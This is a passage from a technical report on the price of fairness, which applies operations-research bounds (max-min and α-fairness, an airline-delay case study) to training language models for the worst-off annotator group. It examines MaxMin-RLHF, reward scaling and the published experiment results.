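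The proof also assumes that the decision maker finds both allocations exactly, which a training run may fail to do. Suppose researchers train a model for the worse-off of two equally weighted groups and measure a 20 percent drop in average reward. Both groups have the same maximum reward, and the lowest possible reward for each is zero. If the utility set is convex, the price of fairness can account for at most 11.1 percentage points of that drop, and the rest must come from poor optimization or measurement error.

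### Players with different maximum utilities

If one airline has far more delay to save than another, equal maxima are a poor assumption. Write $u_j^*$ for player $j$'s maximum. The general bound of Bertsimas and colleagues is

$$\text{price of max-min fairness}\le 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\cdot\frac{\text{average of the } u_j^*}{\text{largest } u_j^*}.$$

The bound on the loss is higher when the largest maximum utility exceeds the average maximum by more. In the network, suppose each short flow now earns 3 units of utility per unit of bandwidth while the long flow still earns 1. The highest possible total is 6. Max-min fairness gives every flow half of its maximum (1.5, 1.5 and 0.5), for a total of 3.5. The loss is 41.7 percent, which equals the bound.

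This result depends on dividing each player's utility by that player's maximum. A rule that maximized the lowest raw utility would give the long flow three quarters of the bandwidth, so all three flows would have a utility of 0.75. Total utility would be 2.25 and the loss would be 62.5 percent, well over the bound. A maximin policy for a language model usually compares raw rewards, so the 2011 theorem covers it only if the groups' maximum rewards are equal or developers rescale the rewards first.

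The rescaling also limits the loss. Under either fairness rule, every player receives at least $1/n$ of their maximum, so the fair total is at least $1/n$ of the highest total and the price cannot exceed $1-1/n$. A 2025 version of *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* proves that the worst case comes arbitrarily close to this limit when one player's maximum is far larger than all the others. For two players the limit is 50 percent, whereas the 2011 max-min formula rises to 55.6 percent. The limit does not apply to raw utilities. If one player could get 1,000 from a shared resource and another could get 1, making them equal leaves each with slightly less than 1 and loses 99.8 percent of the total.

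Cao and colleagues also derive the exact worst-case price of fairness for any given list of the players' maximum utilities. They replace the utility set with a larger one, bounded by a single budget constraint and each player's maximum, that has the same fair solution. The highest total utility in the larger set is at least as high as in the original, so the price is too. Finding the worst budget constraint is then an ordinary optimization problem. In their numerical tests, the 2011 bounds overstated the worst case by more as the maxima became more unequal.

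The 2011 result can also be applied to groups of different sizes. The theorems add up the players' utilities with equal weight, but multiplying each group's reward by its population share turns a weighted average into a plain sum. In the film-review example, the majority's maximum becomes 0.8 and the minority's 0.2. Max-min fairness divides by these maxima, so it still selects the two warm sentences. The 2011 formula gives an upper bound of 44.4 percent on the price of fairness, and the exact worst case is 37.5 percent.

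The price in that example was 25 percent. If the model could not write the two warm sentences, the fair policy would have to alternate between long raves and flat words. Each group would then average 0.5, the population average would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, and the price would be 37.5 percent. Both prices exceed the 11.1 percent ceiling for two groups, which holds only when the groups count equally. When the majority's share $w$ is more than two thirds, the exact ceiling is $1-1/(2w)$, which approaches 50 percent as the minority shrinks.

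### What happens without convexity

The convexity assumption keeps the price from approaching 100 percent. Bertsimas and colleagues show this with a nonconvex example that has two players and three options. The decision maker can give everything to either player, who then gets a utility of 1 while the other gets 0, or split the resources, which gives both a small utility $\varepsilon$. Under max-min fairness, the decision maker picks the split, because the worst-off player gets $\varepsilon$ instead of 0. The total drops from 1 to $2\varepsilon$, so the price is $1-2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, 98 percent of the total is lost.

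If a coin toss decides which player gets everything, each has an expected utility of 1/2, the total stays at 1 and the price is zero. The high price therefore remains only if the decision maker cannot randomize or the players care about what they actually receive rather than their expected utility. Wireless networks can also have non-convex utility sets when transmitters interfere strongly with one another. Caragiannis and colleagues found a similar contrast between divisible and indivisible goods. With $n \ge 3$ players, the highest possible total utility can be arbitrarily many times the total under equal utilities when the goods are indivisible, but at most $n$ times that total when they are divisible.

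### Between the highest total and the highest minimum

A decision maker need not choose between the two extremes. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the analysis to α-fairness, a family of rules that maximize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{u_j^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\ge0,\ \alpha\neq1), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log u_j\quad(\alpha=1).$$

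The parameter α sets how much extra weight goes to players with low utility. A small gain for a player with utility $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0$, all gains count the same and the rule is utilitarian. With $\alpha=1$, which is proportional fairness, a gain counts twice as much for a player with half the utility, and with $\alpha=2$ it counts four times as much. As α goes to infinity, the rule approaches max-min fairness.

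For players with equal maxima and a convex, compact utility set, the price of α-fairness is at most

$$1-\min_{1\le x\le n}\frac{x^{1+1/\alpha}+n-x}{x^{1+1/\alpha}+(n-x)x}.$$

The fraction is the share of the highest total that remains under α-fairness in a network with $x$ links, where $x$ short flows use one link each and the other $n-x$ flows use all of them. The minimum over $x$ is the share for the worst number of links. Setting $\alpha=1$ reduces the fraction to $x/n+1/x-1/n$, which is smallest at $x=\sqrt n$ and gives the 2011 bound for proportional fairness. Letting α grow without limit reduces it to $n/\big(x(n+1-x)\big)$, which is smallest at $x=(n+1)/2$ and gives the max-min bound. The worst $x$ is often not a whole number, so the bound can't always be reached exactly, but Bertsimas and colleagues constructed examples whose gap from it averaged 0.5 percentage points and was at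 most 2.3.

They also bounded the opposite loss, which they call the price of efficiency: the share of the worst-off player's utility that is lost when the decision maker uses α-fairness instead of max-min fairness. The upper bounds below are calculated from their two formulas for four players with equal maxima.

| α | Largest possible loss in total utility | Largest possible loss for the worst-off player |
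|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 82.5% |
| 1 (proportional) | 25.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 32.0% |
| No limit (max-min) | 36.0% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a manager with four parties to satisfy should consider values between about 0.5 and 2, or choose one of the extremes. Beyond 2, the ceiling on the total loss rises by only 6 points, while the worst-off player's possible loss falls from 32 percent to nothing. At 0.5, the guarantee to the worst-off player is so weak that a manager might as well maximize the total. However, the two columns come from different worst-case utility sets, so both losses need not occur in the same problem.

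Their case study shows how far below the ceilings the actual price can be. It returns to the FAA's problem, with four airlines flying about 4,000 flights among 54 airports on two days of severe weather. An airline's utility is the minutes of delay it saves compared with the FAA's existing method, which prioritizes flights in the order of the original schedule.

On May 13, 2005, the schedule with the least total delay would have saved 4,230 minutes, but one of the four airlines would have saved nothing and another would have received more than half of the savings. The max-min fair schedule would have saved 3,870 minutes, or 967.5 for each airline, so the price of fairness was 8.5 percent. On July 27, 2006, two airlines would have saved nothing under the most efficient schedule, and the price of giving all four an equal share was 5.6 percent. With four players, this price can be at most 36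 percent.

Bertsimas and colleagues then repeated the calculation with delay counted per passenger instead of per flight. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so each minute of flight delay avoided for them counted for more. Equalizing the savings now reduced the total by 30.9 percent on the first day and 26.8 percent on the second. Bertsimas and colleagues take these results as evidence that real problems can come fairly close to the worst case, although the losses are only 50 to 60 percent of the maximum of about 53 percent that their formula gives for such unequal airlines. The flights and weather were the same in both calculations, and changing the measure of utility made the loss from fairness roughly four times as large.

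## How conflict between groups sets the price for a language model

The bounds from operations research apply to a language model if the set of group rewards its policies can achieve is convex, no reward is negative, and every group has the same maximum reward. Convexity requires almost no extra assumption, because language models choose their responses at random. The other two conditions depend on how evaluators scale the rewards.

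### Which assumptions carry over

Choosing between two policies at random gives each group a weighted average of its expected rewards under the two, as with the film reviews. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that in reinforcement learning with several objectives, the expected rewards achievable when policies may randomize form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. For one prompt, two groups and three possible responses, this shape is usually a triangle with one response at each corner.

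A limit on KL divergence rounds off this shape but keeps it convex. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that the set of all policies is convex and that KL divergence is a strictly convex function of the policy. A mixture of two policies therefore diverges from the reference model by no more than the average of their divergences, so if both are within the limit, the mixture is too.

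The limit can make the groups' maximum rewards unequal, though. Suppose nurses and patients ask a chatbot what a blood test result means. Nurses want a technical answer and patients want a plain one, and each group gives a reward of 1 to the answer it wants and 0 to the other. The reference model answers technically 90 percent of the time. With a KL limit of 0.105, training can make every answer technical, but it can raise the share of plain answers only from 10 percent to about 26 percent. The nurses' maximum is therefore 1 and the patients' is about 0.26, even though both groups give their preferred answer the same reward.

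The convexity argument also covers every possible policy, whereas a training run searches only among policies that one neural network can represent. Averaging the weights of two networks is not the same as picking one of their answers at random. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar warning about a convergence guarantee for training on several rewards. The guarantee assumes a convex target and exact best responses, but developers optimize a non-convex neural policy with approximate methods. To get a true mixture, developers can keep both models and pick one at random for each conversation. A single model that always gives its most likely answer can't mix answers to any one prompt, but it can come close to the mixture on average by favoring nurses on some prompts and patients on others.

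### Four small cases

The cases below give nurses and patients equal weight, ignore the KL limit and use only one prompt. The rewards are invented, and the prices calculated from them are illustrations, not published results.

| Available answers (nurses' reward, patients' reward) | Highest average | Maximin policy | Its average | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.9, 0.9) | 0.90 | Always the third answer | 0.90 | 0% |
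| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.50 | Each answer half the time | 0.50 | 0% |
| (1, 0.5), (0, 1) | 0.75 | First answer two thirds of the time | 0.667 | 11.1% |
| (1, 0), (0, 0.1) | 0.50 | First answer one time in eleven | 0.091 | 81.8% |

In the first row, the model can write an answer that explains the result plainly and also gives the figures. This answer is neither group's favorite, but it gives each group a satisfaction of 0.9, and no other policy has a higher average or a higher minimum. The price of fairness is therefore zero, even though the groups disagree about which answer is best.

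Without that compromise, every policy has an average of 0.5. Answering technically every time is as good on average as alternating, so the developer can raise the patients' expected reward from 0 to 0.5 without lowering the average. The price is again zero, but now each group is satisfied only half the time. A zero price means that fairness doesn't lower the average, but the model may still serve everyone badly. If the model had access to the user's group, it could give each group its own answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the best policy for the worst-off group would then have the same form as the ordinary policy.

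In the third row, patients get some use from the technical answer, so it has the highest average. Replacing a technical answer with a plain one lowers the nurses' reward by a full point and raises the patients' reward by only half a point. Under the maximin policy, enough answers are replaced to give both groups an expected reward of two thirds, and the price of fairness reaches the 11.1 percent ceiling.

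More conflict does not always mean a higher price. Let $a$ be the patients' reward for the technical answer. The maximin policy gives that answer with probability $1/(2-a)$, and the price is

$$1-\frac{2}{(1+a)(2-a)}.$$

| Patients' reward for the technical answer | Patients' reward if the model always gives it | Reward of both groups under maximin | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
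| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 11.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 8.6% |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0% |

As patients come to dislike the technical answer more, the price of fairness rises, peaks and falls back to zero, while both groups' satisfaction under the maximin policy keeps falling. Nurses and patients disagree about which of the two answers is better in every row but the first. Counting disagreements would therefore give the same result for those four rows, although the price ranges from 0 to 11.1 percent.

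The price also depends on how many prompts divide the groups. Suppose the third case applies to one prompt in ten, and on the other nine a single answer gives both groups a reward of 1. The highest average is then 0.975 and the maximin policy achieves 0.967, so the price is 0.9 percent. The price can be zero even when the groups disagree on every prompt, if they care about different ones. For example, if nurses care much more about dosage questions and patients about questions on side effects, serving each group on the prompts it cares about can give both the highest average and the highest minimum.

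### When a point of reward differs between groups

The last case in the first table is the only one where the two groups have different maximum rewards. Patients can get at most 0.1, so the maximin policy gives the plain answer ten times out of eleven, which lowers the nurses' expected reward to the same level as the patients'. The nurses lose nearly all the reward they could have had, and patients gain 0.09. Rescaling the rewards changes the result completely.

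| How the evaluator treats the rewards | Share of technical answers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards throughout | 9% | 81.8% |
| Each group's reward divided by its maximum to choose the fair policy, but the average taken over raw rewards | 50% | 45% |
| Rewards divided by their maxima for both purposes | 50% | 0% |

The middle row follows the convention of the operations research bounds. For maxima of 1 and 0.1, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* derives an exact worst case of 45 percent, which matches this small example, so no convex problem with those maxima can have a larger percentage loss.

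Which row is right depends on what the numbers mean. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* permits rescaling when utilities only express each player's preferences among the options, but not when they have a shared meaning, such as years of healthy life after a kidney transplant, minutes of flight delay or money. Rewards learned from comparisons are somewhere in between. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the patients' difference of 0.1 means they choose the plain answer only 52.5 percent of the time. They may hardly care which answer they get, or they may be split into two opposed camps, in which case no rescaling can recover the conflict inside the group.

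Rescaling also requires a zero for each group. In the third case, an evaluator might assign 0 to the answer each group likes less and 1 to the answer it likes more. The rewards (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) then become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the price falls from 11.1 percent to zero. This scale gives a price of zero for any prompt with only two answers, so it can't be used to measure how severe a disagreement is.

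*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) fixes the zeros of several learned rewards by assuming a known baseline policy whose expected reward is the same constant for every objective. If the reference model is the baseline for groups and its reward is set to zero, any policy that leaves a group worse off than it was under the reference model gives that group a negative reward, and the bounds no longer apply. Evaluators could instead set zero at a response that every group finds worthless, such as gibberish, if they are willing to assume that it is equally worthless to all groups.

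### What population weights do

So far the two groups have counted equally. Weighting groups by population share has the same effect as giving them unequal maximum utilities, so the limit of $1-1/n$ for $n$ players still applies if every group's reward runs from 0 to 1. Suppose every response pleases exactly one group, and the majority's share of the population is $W$. The utilitarian optimum always serves the majority and has an average reward of $W$. The maximin policy serves each group equally often and has an average reward of $1/n$. The price is therefore $1-1/(nW)$, which approaches the limit as $W$ approaches 1.

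The table compares this price for two groups with the exact worst case for the same population shares.

| Majority's share | Price if each answer pleases only one group | Highest possible price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

When the groups are completely opposed, training for the worst-off group loses no average satisfaction if the groups are the same size. Once the majority exceeds two thirds of the population, complete opposition causes a larger loss than any lesser degree of conflict.

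The price therefore also depends on how evaluators divide people into groups. In a population where 90 percent share one taste, if the other 10 percent form a single group with completely opposed tastes, the price is 44 percent. If they are really four groups of 2.5 percent, each pleased by a different response, the maximin policy gives the majority its preferred response only a fifth of the time and the price is 78 percent. Worst-group satisfaction is then only 0.2, so the average falls by 3.5 points for each point the worst-off groups gain, compared with 0.8 points in the two-group case.

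### Predicting conflict between objectives

Developers would like to know before training whether conflict between groups will greatly reduce average satisfaction. The most direct test so far is *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026), which studies conflict between objectives such as helpfulness and brevity rather than between groups of people. Tsoi and Dönmez took seven pairs of objectives, each including helpfulness, from two datasets. Human annotators scored the responses in HelpSteer, and GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback.

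Tsoi and Dönmez made two measurements before training. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of response pairs for which the two objectives favor different responses, excluding ties. The second is the correlation between a reward model's scores on the two objectives, calculated over the reference model's answers to 400 prompts, with one answer per prompt. This correlation compares answers to different prompts, so it can be high simply because some prompts are easier to answer well.

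Tsoi and Dönmez then trained models with a version of DPO that takes a weight for each objective, using five or six weights for each pair of objectives. A pair counted as compatible at a given weight if the model beat the reference model on both objectives. The models often wrote long, repetitive answers, so Tsoi and Dönmez generated a second set with a penalty on repetition. The last column is calculated from their published scores for the second set.

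| Dataset and second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved | With repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All | All |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All | All |
| HelpSteer, complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 | All |
| HelpSteer, longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 | All |
| HelpSteer, shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | None | None |
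| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | None | All |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | None | All |
| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | None | None |

Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the measurements work for the human-scored data but not for the GPT-4-scored data, where length and repetition distorted the results. Some UltraFeedback models averaged about 970 words per answer and repeated a four-word phrase in more than 95 percent of their answers. Repetition control raised these models' scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on both objectives. It is unclear whether the answers improved or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores, because the same reward model scored the answers with and without repetition control.

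With repetition control, six of the eight settings, including one with a negative correlation, improve both objectives at every weight, so there are fewer trade-offs for the measurements to predict. The conflict rate correctly identifies shorter answers as the hard case but does not predict the difficulty with truthfulness, which conflicts with helpfulness about as often as honesty and complexity do. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

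One experiment trained the second objective's reward model only on response pairs where the objectives disagreed. For instruction-following, the resulting models came close to a trade-off between the two objectives but did not quite show one. The subsets of pairs differed in size and content, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of conflict.

The price can be low even when the conflict rate is very high. Suppose one group cares only about helpfulness and another only about brevity, measured as one minus the verbosity score. Among the six models trained toward shorter answers, the one with the highest average scores 0.647 on average and 0.582 for its worse-off group. The model with the highest minimum scores 0.643 on average and 0.628 for its worse-off group. The price is therefore 0.6 percent, although the two groups disagree on 77 percent of response pairs. A random mixture of two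 of the models could raise the minimum to 0.640 at a price of about 1.1 percent. These figures assume that a point of helpfulness is worth a point of brevity and that the reward model's zeros are meaningful.

Imperfect training can cause a larger loss than that. In a separate experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez trained models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. The model trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness was on average less helpful and more harmful than the one trained with a weight of 0.6, and the 0.9 model was likewise worse on both measures than the 0.8 model.

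Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, are more pessimistic about prediction. They train a single model to follow a balance given in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Earlier methods drew the training balances from a distribution fixed in advance. When Lee and colleagues tried this, using mostly even balances worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, mostly even balances caused the model's range of trade-offs to collapse, and mostly lopsided ones restored it.

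They argue that nobody knows before training which balances will be hard to learn, and that the hard ones change as the model improves. Their method therefore keeps shifting training toward the balances the current model serves worst. It achieved the best set of trade-offs on most of their tasks, and its advantage was largest on balances that a fixed distribution had left undertrained. This supports adapting during training, but a balance can be hard to learn even when the objectives don't conflict much.

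### From objectives to groups of people

Xiong and Singh model groups as sharing the same objectives but weighting them differently. One group might care mostly about helpfulness and another mostly about brevity. If one response scores higher on both objectives, every group in this model prefers it, so the conflict rate between groups can't exceed the conflict rate between objectives. On the HelpSteer figures, groups that differ only in how they weigh helpfulness against correctness could disagree on at most 2.7 percent of response pairs. Real groups may also disagree about what counts as helpful, in which case this limit no longer holds.

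Counting disagreements between groups directly requires several people from each group to judge the same responses, and few datasets provide this. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6 percent of the time, counting ties as a verdict, and named opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. On 246 comparisons from the benchmark MT-Bench, its creators and recruited experts named opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time.

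Some of this may be chance rather than a difference between groups. Suppose experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes, and each annotator independently picked the more popular response 80 percent of the time. When both pairs were unanimous, they would still pick opposite winners in 11 percent of cases. The natural baseline is how often two pairs from the same group contradict each other, which Jha doesn't report. The two experts disagreed on half of all comparisons, so disagreement within a group is large. The result also depends heavily on how researchers handle split pairs. Over all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on the rule for breaking ties.

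Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed on about half of the comparisons, whether the two models were close in quality or far apart.

Yet the disagreements largely cancel out in the averages. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, and switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. A developer choosing one of these models for everybody would pick the same one for experts, for crowdworkers or for the average, so the price of fairness would be zero. Jha warns that six models are too few to rely on this agreement, and estimates that with ten the two groups would order at least one pair differently 86 percent of the time. Such reversals would mostly involve models with nearly equal win rates, though, so choosing the worse-off group's favorite would usually lower average satisfaction only slightly. Training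 can adjust a model's answers prompt by prompt, which leaves more room for conflict than a choice among finished models does.

Replacing people with an AI judge could hide part of the conflict between groups. Three open-weight models that Jha tested as judges agreed with the majority of crowdworkers more often than with the majority of experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Evaluators who used one of these judges to stand in for both groups would probably overstate how well a model served the experts.

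Two other well-known datasets cannot support this kind of count. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judge the same responses. HelpSteer2 has combined scores that aren't linked to individual annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a newer dataset, Community Alignment, with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Half of them made at least 67 comparisons. They were asked to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric, which would tend to make them agree even if their preferences differed.

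## Training on the lowest group reward: MaxMin-RLHF

Measures of conflict can only suggest how much average satisfaction a fair model loses, and measuring the loss requires training one. The best-known method is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024 and which *SharedRep-RLHF* describes as the de facto framework for fairness between groups of annotators. In its largest experiment, the model trained for the worst-off group has a higher average win rate than models trained in the ordinary way, but this doesn't show that fairness raises average satisfaction, mainly because of the baseline.

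### Sorting annotators into clusters

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need to know which group an annotator belongs to, but it does need to know which choices came from the same person. Developers decide how many clusters to look for and start with one reward model for each. An expectation-maximization algorithm then repeats two steps until the clusters stop changing:

1. Assign each annotator to the cluster whose reward model makes that person's recorded choices, taken together, most probable.
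2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators now in its cluster, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose an annotator made three choices. One reward model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the annotator joins the first model's cluster. Small differences compound over many choices. If one model assigns each choice a probability of 0.6 and the other assigns it 0.5, twenty choices are about 38 times as probable under the first model.

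MaxMin-RLHF assigns each person entirely to one group for every prompt, but a person might side with experts on medical questions and with everyone else on recipes. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes MaxMin-RLHF's mixture as static and lets the weight of each subgroup depend on the prompt. Its method also works on ordinary comparison data, without a record of who made each choice.

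### Updating the policy for the lowest group

Once each cluster has a reward model, training the policy is a loop:

1. Estimate every group's expected reward under the current policy.
2. Pick the group with the lowest.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty.
4. Return to the first step.

The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how much the policy changes in one step.

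Chakraborty and colleagues connect this objective to distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a model for the least favorable mix of data it might meet. The lowest group reward equals the lowest weighted average over all possible group weights:

$$\min_g R_g(\pi)=\min_{w}\sum_g w_gR_g(\pi).$$

A maximin policy therefore offers the highest guaranteed average satisfaction to a developer who has no idea which groups will use the model. A developer who knows each group's share of users gives up some average satisfaction by choosing this policy, in exchange for protection against mixes of users that may never occur.

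The loop can also lower average satisfaction without helping the worst-off group. Each update uses only one group's reward. If the worst-off group is indifferent between two responses and everyone else strongly prefers one of them, nothing in the update favors the popular response. The max-min fairness of Bertsimas and colleagues avoids this by raising the second-lowest utility once the lowest can rise no further. MaxMin-RLHF has no such stage, so its final policy can fall short of the best average achievable with the same minimum.

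Picking the lowest group is the most fragile step because it compares the groups' reward levels, which annotators' choices do not determine. Suppose the patients' reward model happens to score responses five points lower than the nurses' model. Patients may then look worst off in every round, in which case the method trains only for them. The published algorithm has no step that puts the reward models on a common scale.

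Reward levels differ in practice, even within one reward model. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) found much higher average rewards on the helpfulness part of a dataset than on the harmlessness part, although the model scored chosen responses above rejected ones in both. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model, from a widely used open family, gives the same response a higher reward when the prompt presents the user as white or male. A group could therefore have a low average reward because the reward model scores responses to its prompts lower, even if those responses are as good as the ones other groups get.

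Newer training algorithms hide this problem without solving it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (where "group" means a batch of responses, not of people) compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. The update therefore doesn't need a common scale, but choosing the group of people with the lowest reward still does.

*SharedRep-RLHF* contains a lemma that would avoid the difficulty. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward under the maximin policy is the one whose ideal policy, found by training on its reward alone, spreads probability over the most responses. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is lowest without changing any group's ideal policy. The lemma therefore can't hold for arbitrary rewards, and developers still have to choose the zero point of each group's reward scale.

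### The theorem on pooled reward models

The case for separate reward models rests on the averaging that pooling causes. Chakraborty and colleagues derive the choice probability that a pooled model aims at:

$$P_{\text{pooled}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_g \eta_g\,P_g(y_1\succ y_2\mid x),$$

where $\eta_g$ is group $g$'s share of the feedback. With two groups, the pooled probability misses a group's own probability by the difference between the groups multiplied by the other group's share. Suppose one group supplies ten times as much feedback as the other and picks the shorter answer 80 percent of the time, while the smaller group picks it 20 percent of the time. The pooled figure is 74.5 percent. That is 5.5 points off for the larger group and 54.5 points off for the smaller one.

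Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how much reward a group loses compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group's choices become more distinctive and as its share of the feedback shrinks. The proof assumes unlimited data and rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. An early version contained an error that Rui Yang and Han Zhao pointed out, and a later version corrects it. In *MiCRo*, Shen and colleagues similarly prove that when the population is a mixture of subgroups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that increasing the model's capacity cannot remove.

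The impossibility theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues separates pooled training from maximin training less sharply than its name suggests. The benchmark is each group's own best policy. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can match both, so the maximin policy also falls short for at least one of them. The theorem also includes no comparison with the utilitarian optimum, so it puts no limit on the price of fairness.

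### The film-review test

The smaller of the two language experiments is the GPT-2 film-review task with its 80/20 split. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on the pooled choices, which produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The paper charts sentiment and length but doesn't give group averages, so the loss in average satisfaction cannot be calculated.

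A large loss in average satisfaction was unlikely here anyway. The majority's choices hardly depended on length and the minority's hardly depended on sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfies both groups almost completely. A policy trained on the true weighted average would probably write such reviews too, because shortening a positive review barely lowers the majority's satisfaction.

*SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the experiment with somewhat different preferences. Its majority wants only brevity, and its minority weights positive sentiment at 70 percent and brevity at 30 percent. When MaxMin training used the true scores as rewards, the mean score was 0.848 for the majority and 0.808 for the minority, which confirms that one policy can serve both groups well.

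With rewards learned from choices, and the same 20 percent minority as in the original, the majority scored 0.523 and the minority 0.673. The population-weighted average fell from 0.84 to 0.55, a loss of 34 percent. Errors in the learned rewards, or in the training that followed, caused this loss. None of it is a price of fairness, because both runs pursued the same maximin objective. The majority had the lower true score despite supplying 80 percent of the data, so a method that correctly identified the worst-off group would have shifted training toward the majority. Smaller minorities do even worse under the method.

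### The test with simulated annotators

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 in place of human annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different instruction for each group and set up three pairs of groups:

- Schoolchild or PhD: answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could.
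- Concise or informative: answers without excess words, or answers that leave out no background.
- Friendly or unfriendly: answers like those of a witty close friend, or answers in an unfriendly manner.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. This was an easy test because every user in a group followed the same instruction.

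For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained pooled reward models on mixtures in which the first group of a pair outnumbered the second by up to ten to one. The table shows how often these models predicted the choices of the schoolchild and PhD groups. The last column, calculated for this report, weights the two groups by the training ratio.

| Ratio | Larger group | Smaller group | Groups counted equally | Weighted by ratio |
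|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the pooled model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss, so a policy trained on it would often move away from what that group wants. Chakraborty and colleagues report total accuracy with the groups counted equally, and by that measure pooling gets worse as the imbalance grows. If the groups are weighted by the ratio instead, accuracy is about as high at 10:1 as at 1:1, because the harm falls on the smaller group, which counts for little in the average.

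MaxMin-RLHF then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts, once under each group's instruction. The next table gives the win rates in percent. The averages use the ratio as weights, and the last column applies the price formula with the pooled model as the baseline.

| Groups | Ratio | Pooled: larger / smaller | MaxMin: larger / smaller | Average: pooled / MaxMin | Apparent price |
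|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild / PhD | 1:1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.0 / 58.8 | −8.8% |
| | 2:1 | 57.78 / 44.00 | 57.50 / 60.00 | 53.2 / 58.3 | −9.7% |
| | 6:1 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 57.50 / 60.00 | 53.8 / 57.9 | −7.5% |
| | 10:1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.2 / 57.7 | −6.5% |
| Concise / informative | 1:1 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.9 / 55.3 | −2.6% |
| | 2:1 | 55.55 / 51.72 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 54.3 / 55.0 | −1.3% |
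| | 6:1 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 51.7 / 54.7 | −5.7% |
| | 10:1 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.2 / 54.6 | −2.6% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 1:1 | 55.85 / 52.62 | 57.78 / 55.56 | 54.2 / 56.7 | −4.5% |
| | 2:1 | 55.56 / 48.89 | 57.78 / 55.56 | 53.3 / 57.0 | −6.9% |
| | 6:1 | 58.06 / 46.67 | 57.78 / 55.56 | 56.4 / 57.5 | −1.8% |
| | 10:1 | 56.00 / 45.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 | 55.0 / 57.6 | −4.7% |

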